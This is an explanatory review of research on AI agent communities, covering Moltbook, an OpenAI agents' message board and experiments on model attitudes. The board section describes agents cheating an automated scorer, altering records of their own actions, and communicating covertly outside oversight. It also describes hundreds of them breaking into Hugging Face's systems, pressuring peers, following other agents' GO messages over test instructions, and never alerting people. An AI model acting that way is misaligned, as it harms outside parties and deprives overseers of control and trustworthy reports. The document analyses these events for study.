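Across the whole site, the average embedding of each day's posts barely moved after the first few days. Individual posts remained very different from one another and didn't form tighter clusters over time. New words and phrases kept appearing and old ones kept disappearing. So the site's overall mix of subjects settled quickly, but agents didn't all start writing about the same thing.

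Next they took each agent with at least ten posts and compared the earlier half of its posts with the later half. Most agents changed only modestly, with no common direction. These agents were as likely to move away from the site's average as towards it.

To test whether agents learn from votes, the researchers compared each group of ten posts by an agent with its next ten. They measured how far the agent moved away from its least popular posts and towards its most popular ones:

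net progress = [d(next, low) − d(now, low)] − [d(next, high) − d(now, high)]

Here d is the distance between two average embeddings, "now" and "next" are the current and next groups of posts, and "high" and "low" are the top and bottom 30% of the current group by score. Suppose an agent writes about chess and cooking, and its chess posts get more votes. If its next ten posts are mostly about chess, they will be closer to the popular posts and further from the unpopular ones, so net progress will be positive. The actual values centred on zero and looked almost the same after the researchers shuffled the scores at random, so votes had no visible effect.

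In the last of these tests, the researchers checked whether an agent's posts became more similar to another agent's post after it commented on that post. They compared the 20 posts the agent wrote before commenting with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no more similar to the post it had commented on, and the results largely overlapped with those for random posts from the same day that the agent hadn't commented on. A version of the test based on wording instead of meaning gave the same result.

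This is good evidence against a strong and general effect, but the test could miss a modest one. An agent probably comments on posts close to what it is already writing about. As it moves on to other subjects, its similarity to any one of those posts will tend to fall, and this could mask an increase caused by the post's influence. Comparing with random posts controls for trends across the site but not for this drift.

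A few accounts may also dominate the result. The three busiest commenters wrote about a quarter of the comments, and Zhang and colleagues found that half the comments in their data were exact duplicates. Li, Li and Zhou analysed commenting events and don't describe weighting agents equally. A script that pastes the same comment under thousands of posts can't learn from them, so including it would pull the average towards zero.

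The researchers also asked agents directly, in 45 posts, to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 of these requests received comments, and only one received valid recommendations, which didn't agree with each other. The researchers conclude that the site had no shared memory of its leading figures. But most of the requests went unanswered, so the result is better evidence of how hard it was to get a reply than of what agents would have recommended.

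### Rewards and hostility

Feng and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about votes. They compared what 9,214 agents posted before and after each agent's most upvoted post. Afterwards, 71% of the agents wrote posts less similar to their profile descriptions, with average similarity falling from 0.345 to 0.256. They interpret this as agents abandoning their stated identities in response to rewards.

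But agents also drifted from their descriptions without any particular reward. In Feng and colleagues' data, the similarity between an agent's posts and its description fell from 0.509 to 0.476 over its first seven days. Many agents probably began by introducing themselves, which would make their earliest posts unusually close to their descriptions. Similarity would then be lower at any later date, whether or not the agent had written a popular post. The figures of 0.345 and 0.256 are also hard to interpret, because both are well below 0.49, which Feng and colleagues report as the typical similarity between a post and a random agent's description. The shuffled comparison by Li, Li and Zhou is a better test, and it found no effect.

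Hostility is a more plausible case of influence. In Feng and colleagues' data, 13.7% of comments were hostile when the original post was hostile, compared with 3.6% otherwise. When an early comment was hostile, 25.9% of later comments were too, compared with 11.1% otherwise. An agent replying to a hostile message has that message in its context, which could easily shift the tone of its reply.

A post's topic could explain part of the pattern, though. Zerhoudi and colleagues classified 36% of political posts and comments as toxic, compared with 3% overall. Two agents might both answer a political post aggressively without either having read the other's comment. Even if agents do influence each other, the effect might last only as long as the thread. Most hostile comments also received no reply.

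### One-way conversations

Many of the claims that Moltbook lacks a society are based on how rarely agents replied to one another. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts, and in 85.6% of threads no comment received a reply. The usual summary measure is reciprocity. Agent A has a link to agent B if A has commented on something by B, and reciprocity is the share of links for which B has also commented on something by A.

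On Moltbook this share was 3.3%, compared with 30 to 60% in human communities online. Moltbook's checklist partly explains the difference. Until about 1 March, it didn't tell agents to look for replies to their own posts, so most picked new posts from the feed. The revised version made answering those replies the top priority, but in the four days of data that followed, the share of threads in which the author took part stayed at about 13%. Zerhoudi and colleagues think the change needed more time, but the result fits poorly with their argument that agents do whatever the checklist contains.

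They also argue that comments had little to do with the posts above them, because the two shared only 3.2% of their vocabulary. This measure divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined, so it is always low when a short comment follows a long post. If a post has 100 distinct words and a comment has 20, five of them shared, the overlap is 4.3%, even though a quarter of the comment's words appear in the post.

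Their topic labels suggest that comments were more relevant than that. Of the comments about identity, 61% were under posts about identity, although the topic made up only 22.5% of all content. Agents evidently responded to what they read but rarely came back to continue the conversation.

### Why the findings seem to conflict

The size and make-up of the data changed greatly within days. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) lists one dataset ending on 31 January with 44,000 posts and another ending on 9 February with 760,000. Li, Li and Zhou's data stop on 8 February, the day before the largest flood of token posts in MoltNet, so their study couldn't have included the complaints that Feng and colleagues found.

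| Study | Data end | Posts with a comment | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Ma and colleagues | 4 February | at least half | 12.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 February | 44.9% | 4.1% |
| Li, Li and Zhou | 8 February | 81% | not given |
| Feng and colleagues | 28 February | 34.4% | 2.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 9 March | 40.4% | 3.3% |

The token posts explain the largest difference in the third column. They made up 57.2% of the posts in MoltNet, where 65.6% of all posts had no comments. If none of the token posts received a comment, then about 80% of the other posts did. That is close to the 81% in Li, Li and Zhou's data, which excludes the most repeated posts. So token spam largely accounts for the finding that most posts on Moltbook were ignored.

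Missing comments particularly affect measured reciprocity, because a link counts as returned only if the dataset contains comments in both directions. If a dataset captures a random share p of the links, the measured reciprocity is p times the true value. Li, Li and Zhou's daily figures add up to about 507,000 links by 5 February, counting a pair again on each day it interacted, while Zhang and colleagues had 148,273. If the missing links were random, the 4.1% reciprocity that Zhang and colleagues measured would imply a true value of about 14%, close to the 12.9% that Li, Ma and colleagues measured. Zhang and colleagues also report that no thread went deeper than four levels, but Zerhoudi and colleagues downloaded the busiest threads more completely and found one with 47 levels. More complete data would therefore make Moltbook look more sociable, though still less so than human communities.

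The rest of the conflict comes from what each study counts as evidence. The studies that found norms measured similar posts or words of disapproval, which can both occur without any agent influencing another. Those that found little society measured returned comments and lasting changes of subject, but a norm can exist without either. For example, an agent might read a complaint about leaked addresses and stop including its user's address in its posts. If it replied to nobody and kept writing about the same things, it would look unsocialized on every measure Li, Li and Zhou used.

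Lasting change was also hard to observe because few agents stayed. Of the agents with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% were last active more than two days before the end of the data collected by Zerhoudi and colleagues. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook's agents as having no memory between sessions, while Li, Li and Zhou list memory as one of the site's distinguishing features. Both descriptions are partly right, because the only memory an agent keeps between sessions is what it writes in its notes.

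De Marzo and colleagues' analysis covers eight months, long enough to follow the agents that stayed. They attribute the site's patterns to the agents' tendency to follow majorities and popular content, which is a form of mutual influence. This influence may not last, because an agent can respond to popular content one day and have no record of it the next.

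## The message board built by OpenAI's agents in July 2026

OpenAI's agents made a message board for themselves in July 2026. It avoids two problems with Moltbook, where nobody can be sure which posts agents wrote and few agents stayed long enough to build anything together. Investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages on the board to the specific agents that wrote them, and could usually read those agents' reasoning.

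About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a shared channel during a security test and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Most were looking for a way to cheat on the test by fooling its automated scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into its internal systems. Some also altered parts of the records of their own actions, which they expected the scorer to read.

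Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how the agents organised themselves, though the researchers relied heavily on an AI model to find and summarise their examples. OpenAI published its own account the same day.

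### How the board began

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and let many run for days. Most of the agents that reached the board ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

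OpenAI's agents had communicated without permission before. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 12 May an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in a software store that many agents used, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 4 July, agents were using the store so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, but the people leading the response did not realise how much the agents had been communicating.

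Agents were leaving messages in the rebuilt store by 17:00 UTC on 8 July. At about 23:00, an agent unaware of these messages started what became the main board. It had concluded that its task was impossible, and it later called itself PHASEONE10841 after that task. Its first message was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", which names the task and the obstacle and asks for ideas. Messages were terse because each was a folder name, and the store limited the length of names. One agent that found the board reasoned, "We've found other agents!" Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

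The next morning, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger reasoning budget. It called itself PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI had part of the name redacted). PHASEONE10841, which was running out of budget, sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. PHASEONE[big] became the board's main coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that originated with it.

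The attack on Hugging Face came to dominate the board on 11 July, when hundreds of agents left other projects to join it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, and OpenAI traced the attack to its agents a week later.

### Names, tags and mailboxes

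Every message meant for other agents began with "zz". The agents' usual tool listed the store's contents in reverse alphabetical order, so the prefix put a message at the top. PHASEONE10841 may have taken it from an unrelated entry that started the same way. Another prefix from the end of the alphabet would have worked about as well, so "zz" is a convention in Lewis's sense, setting aside the difficult question of common knowledge. It also fits Millikan's definition, because later agents reused the prefix they found on the board.

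Agents chose their own names, often from the number or title of their task. The investigators could match names to agents and found that a name usually belonged to one agent throughout. After the "zz", most messages had a tag that indicated their purpose, and many ended with the label that a reply should carry. These were some of the tags:

| Tag | Use |
|---|---|
| HELP, ASK, Q | ask a question or make a request |
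| ANSWER, R | reply |
| INFO, IDEA | share a finding or suggestion |
| OFFER | offer help |
| URG | raise an urgent alert |
| THANKS, SORRY | thank or apologise |
| HOLD, STOP | tell others to wait or to stop |
| GO | tell others to proceed |
| VETO | block a proposal |

Models could have learned most of these words from the way software teams write to one another. The agents used several tags for the same purpose, so they had not settled on a single vocabulary. But Wijk and colleagues often saw agents understand messages that seemed to contain too little context, perhaps because the agents were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks.

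Personal mailboxes have the best-documented history of any convention on the board. An agent called AIC71C created and announced the first clear example on the evening of 9 July because the main list had become too long, but no agent ever used that mailbox.

About five hours later, an agent called 23619E had the same difficulty and the same idea, apparently without knowing about AIC71C's attempt. It recognised that mailboxes were not the convention and decided to introduce them. It made a folder labelled INBOX and posted a note asking others to reply there. Minutes later, it looked for an inbox where it could answer 23619B, an agent with the same task, but found none and posted on the main list as usual. After another five hours, 23619B left a message in 23619E's inbox, and it later made its own, which 23619E used.

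Eight hours after 23619E invented its inbox, an agent called H3BLOSC also had one. Within about seven minutes, another agent had inspected H3BLOSC's inbox, reasoned that it would follow "this new convention" and made its own, which eventually held 124 entries. This is the earliest clear evidence of copying that the investigators found.

The two separate inventions show how a shared prior can look like influence. Instances of one model faced the same overcrowded list and came up with the same remedy. From the messages alone, the later inbox could have been another independent invention, but the agent's reasoning shows that it was copied. The label was still unsettled on 11 July, when a coordinator of the attack asked for replies to its "MAILBOX", the word AIC71C had used.

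### Claims, holds and vetoes

Some of the agents' work depended on things that only one agent could safely change at a time. An agent could declare itself the "owner" of one of these, and the others were then supposed to leave it alone. Before a risky step, an agent could announce its plan and wait for a GO or a VETO.

In one case, a team had prepared a file for its members' use and agreed that only agent B would change it. The file disappeared, and B did not respond. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to put it back. "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" it reasoned. D recalled that agent C had waited before stepping in during a similar emergency, and decided to do the same. It announced a countdown, received no veto, and restored the file. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over.

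This comes close to a norm in Bicchieri's sense. Nobody had ordered D to wait. D used C's conduct as a guide to what team members do and considered what the others would accept. B then thanked D, which confirmed that D had broken the rule in an acceptable way.

In other cases, agents followed the procedure without achieving its purpose. One agent posted a high-stakes proposal and said it would go ahead unless another agent objected, but allowed only about 40 seconds for a reply. None objected in time, and it went ahead. A second agent found that something it had placed under a HOLD had changed anyway, and decided to undo the change and post a VETO. Another complained publicly about an agent whose work was blocking a shared queue: "They ignored our pause requests." This complaint was a form of norm enforcement, although the criticised agent may never have accepted the rule.

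How often agents obeyed holds is uncertain. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra, one of the investigators, says that agents mostly obeyed holds and vetoes, but she and her colleagues did not publish a count. Messages about coordination, which include holds and vetoes, made up only about 6% of the messages that weren't files.

A HOLD may also work as a simple order. One agent noticed that many others were violating a HOLD but decided to follow it anyway. Its choice didn't depend on what the others did, so it looks more like obeying an instruction than following a social norm. Another agent checked whether the board had forbidden a particular use of stolen login details, found no HOLD, and concluded that it was free to try them. It treated the board's messages as the rules for its work, even though the test's instructions had already ruled out such methods.

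### Signatures after a case of mistaken identity

Anyone on the board could post under any name. At about 07:00 on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an unwanted response. Shortly afterwards, an agent called CDA23 announced that future GO messages would need a signature.

A digital signature uses two linked keys. The sender uses a secret key to produce a code for each message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the code is genuine. On the board, a valid signature proved that a message came from the agent that had first published the key, but nothing could prove that this agent was entitled to the name.

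Nineteen agents published keys within about two hours and twenty minutes, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. One agent checked CDA23's first signature and two later ones before it accepted the plan. Another created a key after seeing the first, and intended to use it only for high-stakes messages. At least one agent wondered whether to verify a signature, carried out the action without checking it, and reported that it had acted "per SIGNED" authorisation.

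### "Peers", "the collective" and "exact duplicates"

In messages and reasoning, the agents called the group "the collective", "the team" and "the swarm", and called other agents "peers". PHASEONE[big] thought of PHASEONE10841 as its predecessor, and the investigators also describe PHASEONE[big] as the successor. The agents called those with the same task "exact duplicates", and some of these formed "exact task teams". In the published examples, "exact duplicates" never refers to agents running the same model, though nearly all of them did.

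The word "predecessor" may not be the agents' own, because OpenAI allowed Wijk and colleagues to quote only thirty passages of reasoning directly, and they paraphrased the one containing it. "Collective" is definitely the agents' word. One agent addressed a question to the COLLECTIVE within hours of the board's creation, and another reasoned, "We should obey collective."

Words such as "we" and "our" are a poor guide to shared identity here, as they are elsewhere. When an agent called EARLY[big] considered giving up its task, it asked itself whether doing so "yields oracle for team, but forfeits our chance". "Our" referred to that one agent, and "team" to the others.

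The agents also showed little sign of a collective self-narrative. They passed on records of earlier work, and at least one newcomer wanted to learn the board's history. PHASEONE10841 mistakenly believed that the group began when many agents discovered messaging at the same time. In fact, its own message had prompted most of them. But neither OpenAI nor the investigators report that other agents adopted this account or built on it. The best-known story about the group comes from a person, in a Dwarkesh Podcast essay that describes three successive "civilizations" and compares the two PHASEONE agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great.

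The published accounts also don't record any agent taking a stance on its own treatment. They describe agents calling their tasks impossible, but not complaining about being given such tasks, being kept apart from other agents or being shut down. Where the accounts quote agents expressing frustration or appealing to fairness, the agents are talking about other agents. However, Wijk and colleagues didn't look for such a stance in any of the twelve searches they ran across the transcripts, so some agents may have taken one without the investigators noticing.

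### Agents that risked their own task

Some experiments that could help the group required an agent to risk failing its own task. An agent might have to break something it needed, or try to find out how the scorer worked as it submitted its answer, when it would stop running and so could not learn the result itself. One agent that prepared such an experiment reasoned that the results were "not useful to us, but shared pool. Still add."

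The first volunteers came forward on their own, mostly agents near the end of their budgets. Later, PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find more. Early on 9 July, agent 62370 urged agent 53927 to attempt something that might crash it permanently. 53927 announced the test, promised to report back and was never heard from again. Within ten minutes, other agents declared the loss permanent and warned everyone against repeating the test.

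Agents could put considerable pressure on reluctant peers. KAM1196A agreed to a risky experiment and then asked for two more hours. Another agent, ARVO36861B, replied that KAM1196A had nothing left to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others, and asked it to "please honor commit". KAM1196A reasoned that "Gut says don't throw away" its remaining budget, but "continuity and fairness says go." It decided to keep its promise, though Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm that it did. ARVO36861B's message is one of the clearest examples of norm enforcement on the board, because it pressed another agent to keep its word.

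Whether these were real sacrifices depends on what the agents thought they were giving up. Agents that had seen an answer obtained by cheating called themselves "poisoned" and believed that the scorer would fail them whatever they did next. They were wrong, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, but their belief meant that they did not expect to lose much by giving up their tasks.

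A simple calculation shows how little concern for others such a decision requires. Suppose an agent has a chance p of passing, and its experiment would raise the chance of each of n other agents by d. If it values another agent's success at w times its own, it should volunteer when

w × n × d > p

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing, and volunteering would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. It should volunteer if w is above about 0.017, meaning it values another agent's success more than about a sixtieth as much as its own. An agent that is certain it will fail should volunteer if w is above zero.

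Dwarkesh Podcast cites KAM1196A's hesitation as evidence that agents knew they were making a sacrifice. The hesitation does show that KAM1196A knew it would be giving something up. But KAM1196A and EARLY[big] both thought that their own earlier mistakes had lowered the value of their runs, so neither case shows what an agent would do with a good score at stake, even though EARLY[big] had a very large budget left when it decided that a sacrifice was "rational".

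A better test is an agent called 49903, which had proposed the experiments on the scorer and inspired others to try them. When its turn came, it estimated a benefit of less than 5% and a risk of perhaps more than 20%, and withdrew minutes before submitting. It apparently still hoped to pass. One case isn't conclusive, but the decision matches what the calculation predicts for an agent that values others' success somewhat and its own more.

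### Why agents joined the attack

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the start of the attack joined it, some perhaps only briefly. The share was lower among all 1,200 participants, about 58%, presumably because many had stopped running before the attack or arrived after most of it was over.

To find out why agents joined, Wijk and colleagues had a model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. The investigators did not have time to check the results in detail.

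| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or log-in details | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or reciprocity | 21 |

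The model classified understanding the scorer as the main reason for about 60 of the agents. Information about the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task, so an agent could want it for itself, the group or both. The table therefore doesn't establish that self-interest mattered more than loyalty. Its last row also combines agents that wanted to help with those that expected something in return, so the 21 can't all count as altruists.

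Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agent justified continuing partly by what other agents were doing, as one would expect of a descriptive norm.

Approval from one agent could also overcome another's doubts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it had permission to attack only the test program. Another agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. A few agents refused. One saw what the others were doing, called it "clearly unethical" and decided not to take part.

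Agents could also restrain one another through the board. One agent had found a way to send email and wanted to ask the owner of a private dataset for access. It worried that this might amount to social engineering, manipulating a person to get into a system, and asked the team for "CONSENT or VETO". Another agent vetoed the email for that reason, and the first accepted the decision: "Clear VETO, do not email. Good."

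The veto came from an agent called 38148C, apparently the same one whose discoveries had made it possible to get into Hugging Face. Its objection to deceiving a person probably came from training, since both agents raised the concern themselves. The board added a procedure for settling the matter, which stopped the email in this case but could also restart an attack if the decision was a GO.

### Why no agent told people

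Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that tried to alert people to the cheating or the attack, or considered doing so. They found between three and six that considered it and none that tried.

The agents gave several reasons for not reporting. One thought that reporting exposed log-in details wasn't its task. Another asked itself, "We can notify? No user." An agent in an automated test has no person to talk to, so this was a real obstacle. But the agents spent days working on other obstacles and didn't look for a way to report. The agent that wanted to email a dataset's owner had found a way to contact people outside OpenAI, but thought only of using it to ask for data.

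Some agents reported problems to the message board. When one agent saw a private key exposed in a log, it called on the others to contain the leak urgently. A responsible employee might have reacted similarly, but this agent reported the leak to the group that had probably caused it.

The agents' silence could have arisen without a rule of secrecy. They rarely discussed hiding from people, and the published accounts describe no agent that forbade others to report or punished one for trying. If each agent separately regarded reporting as outside its task, all 1,200 would stay silent without any agreement, and the silence would be a custom rather than a norm.

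### What could explain the cooperation

The agents' shared circumstances explain much of their cooperation. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to take part when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. A trick that fooled the scorer would have worked for every agent, and an agent lost almost nothing by sharing it.

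They don't explain why agents helped when they had nothing to gain. Cotra says a number of agents on the board had tasks that were possible. One had solved its task properly and used the result to confirm that the others' shortcut produced the right answer.

Training is the best available explanation for the agents' cooperation. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents through an official collaboration tool. When it reviewed past training, it found rare cases in which agents without the tool had improvised other ways to communicate. The more serious exchanges, such as sharing data with other agents, increased sharply over one training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI believes the behaviour generalised from training with the tool. By contrast, Anthropic reported in August that current agents struggle when they have to treat one another as distinct, long-lived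 peers. Smooth cooperation therefore doesn't seem to follow automatically from general ability, although the two companies were observing different models in different situations.

How training might lead to self-sacrifice is disputed. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* proposes that OpenAI rewarded groups of agents for their combined score. An agent trained this way would learn to value another agent's success as much as its own, so w in the calculation above would be close to 1. OpenAI did something similar years earlier with agents that played the video game Dota 2. A setting called "team spirit" determined how much weight each agent gave to the team's average reward, from 0 for none to 1 for all. In its accounts of the incident, OpenAI confirms that it trained agents to collaborate but doesn't describe a shared reward.

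A commenter on that page argues that a shared reward isn't necessary to explain the sacrifices. Agents trained to carry out a coordinator's assignments might follow any instruction they come across, even one that ruins their own score. Sacrifices would then depend on who asks and how insistently, whereas agents that learned from a shared reward should base them on how much the group stands to gain. The board has examples of both. Agent 49903 weighed benefits against risks, while the agent that resumed its attack after a GO seems to have responded to the instruction.

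The agents' similarity helps explain how quickly they organised. Copies of a model tend to find each other's shorthand easy to read and to have the same ideas, as the two inventions of the mailbox show. But similarity alone doesn't explain why agents adopted signatures soon after one of them announced the policy. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part, so cooperation didn't require every agent to run the same model.

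The remaining possibility is that agents came to identify with the group. *When models identify as a swarm* argues that this identity could have spread through the board, as each agent that called itself part of a swarm made others more likely to do the same. A commenter on the paper suggests a simpler motive, that agents helped others in the hope of getting help back. The investigators found only a few explicit trades, including one in which two agents agreed to run the same protective program for each other.

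Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, is sceptical of reading plots into this material. He points out that developers tune such models to write out their reasoning because it improves their answers, so a line such as "we should obey collective" may be a working note rather than a statement of loyalty. Rao, in *Walter Mitty effects in AI incident*, observes that such notes still shape what the model does next, and what other agents do if they read them. On this view, the board resembles the internal state of one large system as much as a conversation between individuals.

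The evidence that agents treated members and outsiders differently is weak. They helped one another and attacked Hugging Face, but they had a practical reason for the attack, and the vetoed email shows some regard for an outsider. There was also no rival group of agents for comparison. If an agent from another company had asked for help on the board, the response would have been much better evidence of whether "peers" meant fellow members or anyone useful.

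### What later agents took over

After 13 July, a new set of agents found the board and began to sign their messages too. Wijk and colleagues saw these messages but did not study them because they fell outside the agreed dates. Cotra concludes from OpenAI's timeline that agents running a different model built on the earlier agents' research. Most of the first group had stopped running by then, so the new agents learned the signing convention from the text left behind.

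OpenAI erased the earlier board when it rebuilt the store, so the agents had no old messages to learn from. They still began to communicate again within about a day of the tests restarting. In May they had written notes inside files, but in July they put their messages in folder names, possibly because OpenAI had tightened access to the store in between. The research model had trained while the first board existed, and OpenAI thinks this made it more likely to come up with the idea of using the store this way. The agents' readiness to look for one another could therefore survive the loss of every message, but a practice such as signing was easy to pass on only while the messages remained.

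## Experiments on how models respond to their own treatment and to other models

OpenAI did not try to vary how it treated the agents on the message board, so their silence about it is hard to interpret. Experimenters can deliberately vary how they treat a model and then ask for its views, or put a second model in difficulty and see whether the first one helps. These experiments measure what a model says about treatment and what it does for another model, but they cannot determine whether either model has welfare, in the sense that things can go well or badly for it.

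### Overwork and political attitudes

Hall, Imas and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, tested whether working conditions change the political views that models express. They told each model that it was "Worker C" on a team of four, and had it summarise a technical document according to strict criteria. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied four conditions:

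| Condition | Versions |
|---|---|
| Work | light (quick acceptance and clear feedback) or grinding (five or six rounds of revision) |
| Pay | equal, or unequal because of performance, a coin flip or a bias towards a human-operated system |
| Manager | respectful, or curt and hierarchical |
| Stakes | no warning, or a warning that poor performers might be "shut down and replaced" |

In the grinding version, the manager kept rejecting adequate summaries without explaining why. The experiment covered all 32 combinations of the four conditions, with an average of 115 sessions each. Afterwards, each model rated from 1 to 7 how much it agreed with statements about the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, trade unions, meritocracy and what companies owe to AI. The models also wrote tweets and opinion pieces about their experience.

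All three models questioned the system's legitimacy more after grinding work. The largest change was in agreement that society needs radical restructuring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became more likely to agree that AI companies have an obligation to treat their models fairly, more supportive of redistribution and unions, and more critical of inequality. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did not change on these points.

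Pay and the manager's manners made no big difference, and Hall and colleagues conclude that the kind of work matters more than how a manager treats or pays the agent. But in the grinding work, the manager rejected good work without giving a reason, which is also bad treatment. The agent experienced this five or six times but learned about its pay only once, after finishing the task. Grinding work also left a much longer transcript in the context. Giving some agents five rounds of revision with clear reasons, and others a single unexplained rejection, would help show which part of the grinding condition mattered.

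### How a small shift becomes a large effect

Hall and colleagues put the raw shifts at 2 to 5% of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 of a point. The effect looks larger when they express it as Cohen's d, a standardised measure:

d = (mean after grinding work − mean after light work) ÷ standard deviation

The largest effect was for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a d of −0.6, which is conventionally medium to large. If Sonnet's raw shift was about 0.3 of a point, the standard deviation was about 0.5. Copies of one model give very similar answers, so even a small shift is large compared with the variation between them. Among people whose answers had a standard deviation of 1.5, the same shift would give a d of only −0.2, which counts as small.

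Suppose we pick two sessions at random, one with grinding work and one with light work. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of −0.6 means that the model given the grinding work expresses less faith in the system about 66% of the time. If the work had no effect, this would be 50%. An operator might notice the difference over thousands of sessions but could not infer much from one.

The tweets and opinion pieces are harder to weigh as evidence. "Unionize" and "hierarchy" best distinguished the grinding-work texts from the light-work texts, but a word that is much more common in one set than in the other can still be rare in both.

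### A worker's persona and a suggestive survey

Drawing on Anthropic's research on personas, Hall and colleagues suggest that grinding work leads a model to adopt the persona of someone who does such work in the real world. Models are trained on a great deal of what people write about bad jobs, so this persona would explain why a model might endorse unions after a series of arbitrary rejections. The researchers do not claim that the models are conscious or hold genuine political convictions.

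A commenter on *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* accepts most of this but objects to the term "preference drift", because people's class consciousness rests on material interests and economic dependence, which a model lacks. The commenter thinks the model is completing a familiar pattern, that of a frustrated worker with a bad manager. The disagreement is partly about words, since Hall and colleagues also describe the agents as role-playing. But the two descriptions suggest different predictions. A persona evoked by the scene should fade when the scene changes, while a changed preference should persist in unrelated work.

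The survey may also have evoked the persona. Another commenter suspects that models are more likely to express Marxist views when they are put in a situation that looks like an experiment and then given a political survey, though the commenter allows that this could have the opposite effect. Random assignment addresses part of this objection, because both groups of agents answered the same questions, so leading questions alone would have moved both equally.

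They could still have combined with the working conditions. After five arbitrary rejections, the point of a question about unions is obvious, and a model may give the answer that fits the story. After quick approval, the same question suggests no particular answer. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that some of the models' writing showed clear awareness of being in a study. It would be harder to explain a change in conduct this way, such as agents putting less effort into their next task. Hall and colleagues plan to study shirking and sabotage, but their results so far cover only what models say.

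Models can also produce gloomy text without a story about work. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment with "dysphorics", stimuli that researchers designed to minimise a model's measured wellbeing. After seeing such images, one model described the future in one word, "grim", and wrote about chaos and rebellion when asked for a haiku. The share of experiences that the researchers classed as confidently negative nearly tripled. Because they had designed the images to lower measured wellbeing, this result mainly shows that their search for such images worked, and it doesn't show that the measure tracks anything a model feels.

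### Notes for later agents

Any mood an agent may have normally disappears with its context. Hall and colleagues therefore ran a smaller follow-up in which agents did the task and then wrote two or three paragraphs for a future instance of themselves working in a different setting. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. In a note to "Future Worker C", Gemini 3 Pro advised it to "remember the feeling of having no voice" and to look for ways to be heard, or simply do the task if there were none.

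New agents then received the notes and did the light version of the work. Notes from grinding work still made their survey answers more radical on average. Hall and colleagues call this result preliminary.

This result is some evidence that the persona doesn't disappear as soon as the scene changes, but the note brought part of the old scene into the new context. An agent that has just read about arbitrary rules may answer a question about the system with those rules in mind. Giving some agents a similar note about a stranger's bad job would show whether it matters that the note comes from a "past self".

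The wording of the request matters too. Hall and colleagues compare the notes to a skills file, in which an agent records useful methods for later sessions. But they asked the agent for the most important things it had noticed, learned or realised, which invites reflections on the experience. A request for tips on summarising documents would leave less room for complaints.

For such notes to become a collective self-narrative, later agents would have to read them, adopt the account as their own and pass it on, until agents that had never seen the original repeated it. The experimenters made sure that the new agents read the notes. The survey answers are some evidence that they adopted the account, although doubting the system is not the same as repeating a story about who "we" are. Hall and colleagues describe one hand-over and report no test of whether the second group's own notes would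 have carried the complaint further.

The follow-up shows that a note can pass something on, but one hand-over isn't enough to tell how much survives repeated hand-overs or whether new experience replaces it. If each note passes on half of the shift in attitudes, only about 3% remains after five hand-overs with light work in between. If every agent instead does grinding work that adds 0.3 of a point, the shift grows towards 0.6 of a point and levels off.

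### Stories over many hand-overs

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested much longer chains, using ideas they had planted. They let two agents exchange messages, then cleared their contexts, leaving only their files. If the second agent had written down the idea along with something likely to make it spread the idea further, it went on to meet a fresh agent. Some chains ran for ten meetings. The fresh agents began with OpenClaw's default persona file.

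An idea can keep spreading when each agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the share of meetings in which one agent passes the idea to another. If that happens in one meeting out of five, for example, each agent must meet more than five others for the idea to keep spreading.

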